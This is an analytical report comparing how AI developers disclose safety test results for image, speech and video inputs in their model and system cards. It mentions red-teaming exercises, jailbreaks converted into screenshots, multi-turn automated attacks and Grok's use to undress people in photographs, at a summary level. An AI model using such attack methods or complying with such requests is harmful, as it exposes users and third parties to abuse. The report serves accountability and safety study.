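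In the safety half of the Fable 5.1 card, images appear in tests of computer and browser use, where a model may work from screenshots. Those tests mostly address what the model does as an agent, which is a different problem from a person uploading a photograph to a chat and asking a harmful question about it.

A contents list can't show whether the three-part test includes such requests. If pictures are mixed in with the typed requests, the harmless response rate already reflects them, but a combined rate could hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of the requests included a picture, and a model responded harmlessly to 99% of the typed requests but only 80% of those with pictures. Its overall rate would still be just over 98%. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by group in the original model card for much the same reason.

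### The cards for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion).

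Pictures could matter a great deal for two of these topics. Someone might photograph a home laboratory and ask why a drug synthesis failed, or upload a picture of a former partner's new street and ask where it is. The summary describes the changes only by topic, so readers can't tell whether photographs played any part in them. The Claude 3 exercise also covered illegal substances, and repeating it with the same prompts would have shown whether the newer model had a similar problem when the request came with an image.

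Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists vision among the areas of improvement. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that the model reads detailed images and PDFs, and refers readers to the system card for safety results.

The product page also describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When these safeguards flag a query, the product often sends it to a less capable model. The description does not distinguish typed queries from queries with images, so it is unclear whether the safeguards examine images.

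The Fable 5.2 card seems to have the same structure as its predecessor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, keeps the card's section numbers in his headings. In his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards and harmlessness are still section 4 and agentic safety is still section 5. None of the 37 headings mentions images. This is only weak evidence that the card has no image safety results, because Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card and might well skip a test that had not changed.

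### Possible explanations

In the summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic does not explain why image safety has no section of its own.

Anthropic may include images in its harmful-request tests without reporting those results separately. By the time of Claude 3, its usage policy already applied to both image and text prompts, so its testers might have seen little reason to split the score by type of input. If the tests do include images, Anthropic could publish the missing figure without running a new test.

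Anthropic may instead run separate image tests and keep the results to itself, as it did in October 2024. It could have a good reason to withhold detailed examples of successful attacks, since these would help other attackers. That reason applies much less to an overall pass rate, however, and in 2024 Anthropic published both the rate and some of the pictures.

Anthropic might also regard image risks as covered by its other tests, particularly those of computer use, which show how a model behaves when its input is a picture of a screen. But these tests are not much like the Claude 3 exercise, in which the user supplied the image and the harm could depend on what it showed. In tests of prompt injection, the hostile material comes from a third party and the user is the victim. In tests of malicious computer use, the user has bad intentions, but the screen is mainly where the model would carry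 out the task.

A last possibility is that Anthropic stopped testing harmful requests with images as a separate category because the models had become too good at the test. OpenAI retired an older text test for that reason, and Sonnet had only three failures left on Anthropic's test in 2024. But high scores would be a better reason to write harder prompts than to drop the category, because both problems Anthropic found in 2024 were in responses that had passed as harmless.

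The October 2024 addendum makes unpublished or combined testing more likely than no testing. But the addendum is two years old and describes a model that completed 14.9% of the tasks on a standard computer-use benchmark. Anthropic's current models can do far more with images, so the addendum's statement about red teaming is weak evidence of how safely they respond to images now.

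## What does Google report about image inputs?

Google publishes a separate safety result for images in its Gemini model cards, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 but apparently has not for its recent models. The result is one row in a table and shows only the change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "+3.1% (non-egregious)". This means that the new model broke Google's content rules more often than its predecessor did when requests included images, though a reader could easily mistake the figure for an improvement.

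### Cards, technical reports and framework reports

Google divides its safety reporting among model cards, technical reports and separate reports on severe risks. Google DeepMind describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews", and they are deliberately short because the technical reports give the detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares technical reports to academic papers and refers readers to the one on Gemini 2.5 for more about that series.

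This arrangement works only if the longer documents are published and cover the subject. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without even a card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A Google spokesperson said the company had run its tests before the release, in which case only the reporting was late. The card came out in April, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google said that a fuller technical report would follow.

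Seven months later, Google wrote that the Gemini 3 Pro card held more essential information than earlier cards. The additions it named were about training data, distribution and intended uses, so they add little about image safety. The card's text refers readers to a web page for the methods behind its capability benchmarks and to another report for severe risks, but it doesn't refer them to a fuller account of the image safety test.

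Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. The report groups these risks by kind of harm, and any of them could involve an image.

Google arranged its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in a similar way. The headings in its chapters on misuse and safeguards name the harms, and none mentions images. Google may still have used images in those tests. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, criticized the earlier framework report more broadly, calling it "highly frustrating to read" because it withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He still did not believe that Gemini 3 posed a severe-risk problem.

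### One row for images

The card's evidence on everyday harmful requests with images is in its content-safety table. Three of the table's five rows measure safety, one each for typed requests, requests in several languages, and requests with images. The other two measure the tone of the model's refusals and how often it refuses borderline requests that it could have answered safely.

Google calls the image row "Image to Text Safety", meaning that the model receives an image and replies in writing. A program scores the replies against Google's safety policies, which cover six kinds of content:

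- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide or instructions for causing harm
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

Google has published the same kind of table for cheaper and faster models. The figures below come from the Gemini 3 Pro card and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). A plus sign means the newer model did worse.

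| Model | Compared with | Typed requests | Several languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | No change |

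It used to be hard to tell whether a score meant an improvement or a regression. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google describes the scores as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", which, read literally, would make −10.4% for typed requests a large decline. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but these markings are lost when the table is copied as plain text or printed in black and white. The only other clue is the label "non-egregious", which would make no sense beside an improvement.

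Google made the table clearer in the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash by writing "Lower is better" beside each safety score and giving the changes in percentage points. These scores evidently measure how often a model's replies break the policies, so a change of +3.1 means about three more violations per hundred image prompts.

The summaries above the tables are more favourable than the image results. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". That was true of typed requests, where the improvement was large, but the model did worse on image safety, which the summary does not mention, and very slightly worse across languages. Its rate of wrongly refusing borderline prompts also rose by 3.7 percentage points.

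The text and image results also often change by different amounts or in different directions. Gemini 3 Pro improved a lot on text requests but got worse on requests with images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed on text requests but improved by more than twenty points on requests with images. If safety training carried over fully from text to images, the two sets of scores would probably be more alike. The prompts in the two tests may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the training fails to carry over fully, but it is a good reason not to use a text score in place of an image score.

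### What a change leaves out

Readers can't tell how often a model fails from the change in its failure rate alone. If one model's failure rate on image prompts rose from 0.5% to 3.6% and another's rose from 30% to 33.1%, both would score +3.1. The first would be about seven times as likely to fail as before but would still rarely do so, while the second was already unsafe and would be slightly more so.

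The reported changes do set a minimum for the older model's failure rate. A failure rate cannot fall below zero, so if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 21.7 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have failed on at least 21.7% of the image prompts. The prompts were probably difficult, and the grading program may have flagged some safe replies, so the rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower. Even so, this is a serious weakness, and a table of changes reveals it only when a later model improves on it. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed on at least 3.1% of its image prompts.

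Google also doesn't report the number of prompts, which matters most when the changes are small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement of 0.33 points could be one reply in a set of 300 prompts, or 33 in a set of 10,000. If both models failed about 3% of the time and each answered its own random selection of prompts, Google would need roughly 20,000 prompts per model to distinguish a difference of 0.33 points from chance. It would need fewer if both models answered the same prompts. Google reasonably describes Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as consistent with its predecessor's, but in the same paragraph it says that the newer model "outperforms" the older one on safety.

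The single image score also combines all six policies. A model that recommended quack cures for photographed rashes more often could get the same score as one that more often explained how to use a photographed weapon. Google doesn't report scores by policy. It also doesn't publish sample prompts, so readers can't tell how many of the requests depend on the picture and how many would be just as harmful without it.

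Small declines could build up unnoticed, because Google often compares a model with the one just before it. Google DeepMind dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If image safety slipped by 0.4 points with each release, it would be two points worse after five releases, though no single card would contain an alarming number. Adding up the changes from successive cards isn't a reliable way to check for this, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results in one card are not directly comparable with those in earlier ones.

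The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is inconsistent about which earlier model it uses for comparison. Its table uses Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote on tone refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The footnote also explains how to read an instruction-following score that isn't in the table. Both are probably leftovers from an older card. They don't affect the image score, but they suggest that Google fills in a standard form for each release.

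### The manual review

Google plays down the declines in its tables. It says it expects automated scores to vary, so its staff review flagged replies for egregious or dangerous material. Google reports in the Gemini 3 Pro card that this review "confirmed losses were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". The same sentence appears in the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

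Google gives no figures to support this. It does not say how many replies the reviewers read, how many of them involved images, or what counts as egregious. It also groups false positives, which are safe replies, with replies that are "not egregious", which may be real but milder violations. Google's sentence would be true if 90% of the flagged replies were false positives, and the image result for Gemini 3 Pro would then be little cause for concern, but it would also be true if 90% were mild violations and the model really had become less safe with images.

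The word "overwhelmingly" also leaves room for a few egregious replies. Google labels Gemini 3 Pro's image score "non-egregious", which seems to rule them out, but it doesn't explain how it decides when to use the label. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card doesn't use the label for the rise of 1.17 points for typed requests.

False positives are a weaker explanation for a change in the failure rate than for a high failure rate. If the program wrongly flags 5% of replies from both the old model and the new one, those mistakes cancel out when Google subtracts one rate from the other. False positives could explain the rise of 3.1 points only if the program made more mistakes about Gemini 3 Pro than about Gemini 2.5 Pro. That could happen if, for example, the newer model described a violent photograph in more detail and the program mistook the detail for approval. OpenAI found a similar grading problem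 in its self-harm test with images. But Google would need to review replies from both models to show that this caused the rise, and it mentions no such comparison.

Google's review, like OpenAI's, misses any harmful replies that the program passed. Google says it is refining its tests to reduce both kinds of error, but it does not give a rate for either.

### Red teaming and assurance tests

The image score comes from what Google calls training and development evaluations, which it runs throughout a model's training to monitor progress. This makes the score weaker evidence for outsiders, because a team that sees the same test repeatedly may end up improving the score more than the behaviour. Google also says that the table covers only "some of" these evaluations, so it may have other image results that it hasn't published.

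Human red teaming is more independent because Google gives it to specialist teams outside the group that develops the model. These teams look for weaknesses across all the safety policies and pass only high-level findings back to the developers. That restriction is sensible, because developers who saw every successful attack could train the model to resist those attacks but not similar ones. Google also uses automated red teaming on a larger scale.

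Google summarises the results of its human testing in a few sentences. Gemini 3 Pro met the launch thresholds set by Google's child safety experts, and its performance across the content policies was "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The teams also looked at a wider range of problems outside the strict policies and found no egregious concerns. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro.

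Google does not break down any of the human results by type of input. The red teams' favourable verdict on Gemini 3 Pro and the model's worse image score could both be correct. The automated test used a fixed set of image prompts, while the red teams' verdict covered the content policies as a whole. If most of their attacks were typed, the large improvement on typed requests could easily have outweighed a decline with images. Alternatively, the red teams may have attacked the model with many pictures and found no decline, which would be the best available evidence that the automated score was misleading. Google could settle the question by publishing the red teams' image results separately.

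Google has also used the term "assurance evaluations" for internal tests that it keeps apart from the development team. Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson mentioned them in April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no card. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, but not assurance evaluations. Google says the list is incomplete, so it may still run them. It may also have merged them with human red teaming, since a separate team does both. Either way, the card contains no image score from a test that the developers couldn't see.

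Google doesn't specify in the card whether the image test included the filters in its products. It lists safety filtering as a product-level protection, separately from the training methods it used to make the model safer. Because the test took place during development, it probably measured the model alone. If so, the Gemini app might block some of the pictures that caused failures, but the card doesn't include a figure.

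### What has changed since the first Gemini models

Google described its safety training for images more directly in 2023. In the technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), it reported applying instruction tuning "in both text and multimodal settings". Instruction tuning trains a model on example replies and on people's judgements of its answers. Google used it to try to make the models more helpful while reducing harmful and invented replies.

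In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google lists similar training methods but doesn't specify which kinds of input they covered. It does say it filtered harmful material from the training data in "text, and other modalities". The later cards add a regular image score that shows whether a model got better or worse, but give less detail on how Google trained the model to handle harmful images.

Readers may also have to check several cards to find what explanation there is. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies and the approach to testing. They must go to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the same information about Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them in turn to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable use.

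Google has previously been more open about why a model's safety results declined. In 2025 it confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on safety with both typed requests and images. In its report on the model, it pointed to a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to the safety policies, since a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow more of those that break the policies.

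Google gives no such explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's decline in safety with images, and that explanation may not apply. If the model had simply become more willing to comply, it should have refused fewer borderline requests, but it refused more. It may have become more cautious with typed requests and less cautious with images. Google doesn't split the refusal score by type of input, so the card doesn't show whether this happened.

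## What do other developers report?

Microsoft, Meta and xAI all release models that accept images, but some report much more than others about how safely the models respond to them. Microsoft has published scores on image sets that anyone can download. Meta scores safety separately for each kind of input but does not publish the scores. xAI publishes refusal rates but describes no refusal test that uses images, even in cards issued after people had used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress strangers in photographs.

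### Microsoft and the public test sets

Microsoft's Phi models are small, and anyone can download them. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) covers Phi-3.5-Vision, an early Phi model that accepts images. Microsoft trained it for safety, first on examples of good replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Microsoft tested the trained model on an internal set of prompts with images and on two public sets, RTVLM and VLGuard, and had its own red team examine it.

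The safety training improved the scores on all three sets. Microsoft broke down the results for VLGuard and the internal set by type of harm, and found the training helped in nearly every category. Google reports a single image score, with no breakdown by type of harm.

Microsoft described its methods more fully for a later model, Phi-4-Multimodal, in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). One test used the Azure AI Evaluation SDK, Microsoft's software kit for testing models, which sends the model a picture and a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply. A specially trained version of GPT-4o then grades the reply for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hateful or unfair content, and scores its severity. A severity score can distinguish a tasteless joke about a photographed injury from instructions for inflicting one, whereas OpenAI's image test only counts each response as safe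 or unsafe.

Microsoft also ran the two public sets on Phi-4-Multimodal and four other models. The scores evidently run up to 10, with higher being safer.

| Test set | Phi-4-Multimodal | Phi-3.5-Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTVLM | 6.39 | 5.44 | 3.86 | 4.78 | 6.81 |
| VLGuard | 8.91 | 9.10 | 5.62 | 8.33 | 8.90 |

Microsoft's newer model, Phi-4-Multimodal, scored almost a full point higher for safety than its older Phi-3.5-Vision on RTVLM but slightly lower on VLGuard. GPT-4V came first on RTVLM and third on VLGuard. Microsoft published both scores, which is helpful because a developer that published only one could choose the more flattering one.

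Anyone can check the 8.91 score by downloading Phi-4-Multimodal and VLGuard and repeating the test. They might get a somewhat different score, because it depends on the grader and on settings such as the wording around each prompt, but they could read the replies and judge whether the grader was right. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's image scores this way because OpenAI hasn't published the requests behind them.

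One drawback of public test sets is that developers can train on them. Microsoft trained a newer model on VLGuard, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026). This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a later VLGuard score harder to interpret. Even if Microsoft kept the test questions out of the training data, the model would have been trained on pictures and requests of the same style, so a high score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle a photograph a user uploads.

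For this newer model, Microsoft reports a "defect rate" of 1.4% for typed requests and 4.5% for requests with images, based on an automated content safety evaluation. Microsoft calls the second measure "Image to Text Safety", a name Google also uses, but Google publishes only the change from an earlier model, not the failure rate itself.

The model failed about three times as often with images as with text. This would be expected if safety training carried over only partly from text to images, but the image prompts may also have been harder. The table doesn't give the number of prompts. If Microsoft used about 230 of each kind, the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and most automated tests use more prompts than that.

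Outsiders can run VLGuard on the newer model too, but they would need Microsoft's prompts to reproduce the 4.5%. Microsoft promises to release all its evaluation logs, but it says this while discussing tests of ability, so the promise may not cover the safety tests. If it does, readers could check the grading of each reply.

### Meta's private scores

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers everyday harmful content in three of its roughly 150 pages. Those pages describe one of the more careful methods any developer has published for testing images, but include no results.

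Meta keeps a set of test prompts for each of dozens of risk categories and doesn't train on them. Some prompts directly request forbidden material, and others describe ambiguous situations that call for judgement. Meta runs them through Meta AI, the chatbot built on Muse Spark, and uses language models that it has calibrated against human judgements to identify replies that break its rules. It then calculates a violation rate for each kind of input and output that the model supports, and repeats the tests in groups of widely used languages.

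Scoring images separately avoids the problem of a combined rate, and withholding the prompts makes the results more independent than Google's image score. Meta also tests the chatbot with its filters on, so the results should be close to what users experience.

Meta reports only that Meta AI met its launch requirements. In the two categories it gives as examples, violent crimes and suicide or self-harm, violation rates were below Meta's thresholds in every language and modality it tested. Meta doesn't disclose the thresholds, and the result would be impressive if the limit were 1% but not if it were 10%. Meta also sets its standards partly by measuring other companies' assistants, so a pass could mean only that Meta AI is about as safe as its rivals.

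It is unclear why Meta withholds these figures. Meta notes that the industry has no agreed standards for such tests and warns against using its comparisons with competitors to rank products by safety. Those concerns justify publishing the numbers with a caution, as OpenAI does. Meta isn't generally reluctant to publish bad results. In the same document, it reports that automated attackers that adapted over several messages got past Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

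Meta publishes one figure on how Muse Spark handles images. When asked CharXiv questions with the charts removed, a test OpenAI also uses, the model invented an answer 35.0% of the time. That was the lowest rate among the models Meta compared.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) lists no content safety section in its table of contents. "Multimodal" appears there only under general capabilities, as in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1. Meta presents the report as a continuation of the April report and reuses its methods, so Meta may well have repeated the image tests.

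The change matters because Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version that Meta offered to outside developers. The April content tests covered Meta's own chatbot, which ran the model with Meta's instructions and filters. A developer who builds a homework app on Muse Spark 1.1 changes that setup. Meta applies some safeguards to its developer service but recommends that developers add their own controls, including safeguards that fit their application's policies. The homework app's developer would want to know how often the model gives harmful replies to photographs.

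### xAI and the Grok photographs

xAI started later than its competitors with this kind of document. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. In it, xAI groups its safety tests by the model's behaviour: its potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies, and abilities that could serve both good and harmful ends.

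xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on 17 November, a few weeks before the trouble with photographs began. xAI had tested refusals with single requests that broke its safety policy, and another model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. xAI also used input filters to reject certain requests, including those involving child sexual abuse material. Where it describes the filters, it doesn't specify whether they examined pictures.

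In December 2025, asking xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real people became a trend on X, the social network it is built into. Users replied to photographs with instructions such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". *Grok by xAI*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, cites reports that Grok produced nearly 6,700 images an hour. The review also says that Grok could make sexually explicit fakes of real people, including minors, without their consent.

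A refusal test that uses only typed requests could easily miss this problem. "Put her in a bikini" is a reasonable request for a picture of a cartoon character or a shop mannequin. It is abusive when the picture shows a real woman who hasn't agreed to it, and far worse when it shows a child. A filter that checks only the text can't tell these cases apart. A check that examines the uploaded picture and the instruction together, as OpenAI's does for its image generator, could distinguish them.

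The failure is also harder to document because xAI splits its product between two models. Grok's main model replies in text and passes requests for pictures to a separate generator, Grok Imagine, so a card about the main model could be accurate and still leave out the harm. People on X saw only one account that accepted their photograph and returned an altered version. A useful safety test would have covered that whole process, from the uploaded photograph to the finished image.

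xAI responded to the public backlash by changing its image generation by 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), last updated on 22 January, covered the Grok app, the website and the account on X, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Five days later, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok and xAI were under investigation over the spread of explicit AI-generated images of women and children.

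xAI published its next available card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), on 7 April. It doesn't mention the episode or describe any refusal test with uploaded photographs, although Grok 4.20 accepts images and can call on Grok Imagine when it runs on X. xAI reused the refusal test from its earlier cards, with several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00. (xAI rounds to two decimal places, so a set of 3,000 requests could include up to 14 failures.) Some of those requests may have come with pictures, but xAI doesn't say so.

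xAI uses images in some of its tests of dangerous capabilities. One test, FigQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions about figures in biology papers, which xAI uses to help judge whether a model could assist someone in making a biological weapon. Grok 4 answered 29% correctly and Grok 4.20 answered 66%, compared with a human score of 77%. xAI attributes the improvement to training on several kinds of input. It partly addressed the risk of misuse by adding filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but it doesn't specify whether they would catch a dangerous question that depends on an uploaded figure.

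xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August and revised five days later, has more safety results but the same gap. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as "primarily a text model" that also accepts images. The model gave forbidden help in response to 0.93% of general harmful queries and to none of the prompts in a child safety test that used conversations of several turns. xAI says that it translated the general queries into five languages, which suggests typed text. It doesn't describe either test as including pictures.

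The gap is clearest in biology. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses images, when xAI ran the model without its usual safeguards. In a separate test, the model refused all the dangerous biology queries. xAI doesn't say whether those queries included images, so the published results don't show whether Grok would refuse to diagnose a photograph of a failed experiment.

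The August card doesn't cover photographs of people. This is partly excusable because xAI first offered Grok 4.6 to software developers and office workers, and planned to bring it to X and its consumer apps later. A programming assistant receives fewer photographs of strangers than a social network does. But developers could already send it any kind of picture, and xAI applies some of its filters, including those for child sexual abuse material, only on "some deployment surfaces".

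### When anyone can download the model

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Microsoft's Phi models have open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger open-weight model, released in October 2026, that accepts images and can run on two desktop computers.

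Gaps in a developer's documentation matter less when a model's weights are open, because outsiders can run the missing tests. For its comparison, Microsoft could itself run both LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A downloaded copy also stays the same, so a researcher can repeat a test on it years later, whereas the older models in OpenAI's comparisons may have changed between system cards.

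Whoever runs the model, however, becomes responsible for system-level safeguards. Meta offers a separate filter, Llama Guard 4. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a classifier that can check both text prompts and prompts that combine text and images. The operator has to install it, and someone running a model at home can leave it out.

The same weights may therefore be much safer on one website than on another. Muse Spark Open was available on seven hosting platforms on the day of its release. NVIDIA hosts another Meta model with open weights, Muse Glimmer, which accepts screenshots, charts, documents and other images. NVIDIA states on its page for the model, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), that it neither owns nor developed the model. To know what happens to a harmful photograph, a customer needs both Meta's results for the model and NVIDIA's account of any filters around it.

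Operators can also change how a model processes images, for example by choosing how many tokens a Gemma 4 model uses for each one. A model that recognises a weapon at a high token setting might miss it at the lowest, so a safety score from one setting may not hold at another.

People can also retrain an open model, which may remove its safety training. Meta left malicious retraining out of its April assessment of Muse Spark because it assumed that users had no access to the weights. That assumption does not hold for Muse Spark Open. Meta gave the open model extra safety training and says the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The safety section of the announcement contains no figures. It refers readers to a separate model card for detailed results, and Meta has also promised a full evaluation report.

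Retraining can make a model safer, too. The research institute ETRI built an image-checking component into LLaVA to produce SafeLLaVA, which answers questions about a picture while checking for unsafe content in 20 categories. ETRI's SafeQwen2.5-VL works similarly. Outsiders couldn't make such a change to a model they can reach only through a company's website.

Developers of open models need to report how the model responds to harmful images without filters, because the model itself is the only part every user is certain to have. Microsoft's scores on public test sets are well suited to this. Readers could learn little about Muse Spark Open from Meta's April content safety tests, even if Meta published the numbers, because those tests covered a chatbot with filters.

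The table below covers safety tests with images, but not tests of ability. Meta's July report doesn't cover its newer model, Muse Ember, which Meta announced later in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). The table also leaves out Amazon, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which doesn't mean they report less.

| Developer | Model and date of document | Image safety tests mentioned | Method described | Numbers given |
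|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-3.5-Vision (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-Multimodal (March 2025) | Yes | Yes, including public test sets | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (March 2026) | Yes | Briefly | Yes, a 4.5% defect rate |
| Meta | Muse Spark (28 April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Only for questions about missing images |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July 2026) | No content safety section in the contents | No such section listed | No such section listed |
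| xAI | Grok 4.20 (7 April 2026) | No | No | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (12 August 2026) | No | No | No |

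## What do the cards say about speech and video?

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gives safety scores for the same requests in typed and spoken form. The image sections in OpenAI's recent cards have no such comparison. GPT-4o processes sound directly and replies aloud after an average of 320 milliseconds, about as quickly as a person would. Google has since released several models that process audio, and in some cases video, in real time. Two of the cards it published for such models in 2026 contain no safety scores.

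OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts neither sound nor video, so its card has no safety test results for either. OpenAI offers speech through separate models, such as GPT-Realtime 1.5.

### The GPT-4o red team

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI gave them successive versions of the model in four phases.

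| Phase | Testers | Inputs | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Early versions, in single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Versions with early safety measures, in single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Versions with improved safety measures, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Near-final versions, in real-time conversations through the iPhone app |

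The testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. They didn't use the app that customers would have until the last phase. The app lets a person talk over the model or point a camera at something while asking about it.

The testers tried to get the model to produce forbidden material, such as illegal erotic content and encouragement of self-harm. They also looked for problems that matter more with speech, including impersonation, identifying people and reading their emotions. OpenAI doesn't report how often they succeeded. It used their findings to design tests with numerical scores, and sometimes replayed their attacks in various voices to see whether its protections still worked.

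### The same requests, typed and spoken

For many of those tests, OpenAI converted its existing typed prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system. It then played the recordings to GPT-4o and scored a transcript of each spoken reply. OpenAI had similarly turned typed jailbreaks into screenshots to test GPT-4V. Because the words stay the same, a lower score for speech than for text would suggest that the model's safety training had not fully carried over to speech.

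OpenAI published one set of results in the body of the card and another in an appendix. "Not over-refused" is the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Measure | Typed (body) | Spoken (body) | Typed (appendix) | Spoken (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refused | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The typed and spoken scores are within two points of each other in both sets, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that refusals carried over well from text to speech. But 7% of the model's replies to spoken requests were unsafe in the first set, compared with fewer than 0.5% in the second. OpenAI describes the method in almost the same words both times and doesn't explain the difference. It may have used different prompts or different versions of the model.

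The appendix also has scores for six of the more serious kinds of harm. GPT-4o did at least as well with speech as with text on all six. The biggest gap was on nonviolent crime, where it scored 0.97 for typed requests and 1.0 for spoken ones. The lowest spoken score was 0.98, for sexual content involving minors, where even a 2% failure rate is troubling. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so some of these differences could be due to one or two replies.

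Speech might look slightly safer because people expect spoken answers to be short, which leaves less room for harmful detail. Scoring transcripts could also miss some harm because they don't record tone, so an acceptable sentence spoken in a cruel, mocking way would pass.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI added a filter that transcribes what the user and the model say and checks both transcripts for harmful language. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech more tightly than the same content in text, because hearing it may affect people more. Like the scoring, the filter checks words but misses how someone says them. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether the filter was running during the scored tests.

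OpenAI did not extend its conclusion about refusals to everything GPT-4o does. It tested the model's medical knowledge with 22 text-based evaluations and wrote that further testing was needed to see whether the results would hold for speech. A patient who asks about a dose aloud therefore can't assume that the model will answer as accurately as it did in the written tests.

### Identifying people by voice

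OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voice, though the model may name a person whom the words themselves identify. For example, GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but it should refuse to say who is talking if a celebrity reads out a shopping list.

An early version of the model refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The share of permitted questions answered rose from 70% to 83%, so the released version still wrongly refused about one in six. That tradeoff is reasonable, because failing to recognise Lincoln is a nuisance, while naming a private person from a recording could help a stalker.

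OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's guesses about a speaker's traits, which it divided into two kinds. The model should refuse to guess traits that can't be determined from a voice, such as intelligence, religious beliefs and criminal history. For traits that may be audible, such as accent, it should give a hedged answer, for instance that the speaker sounds British.

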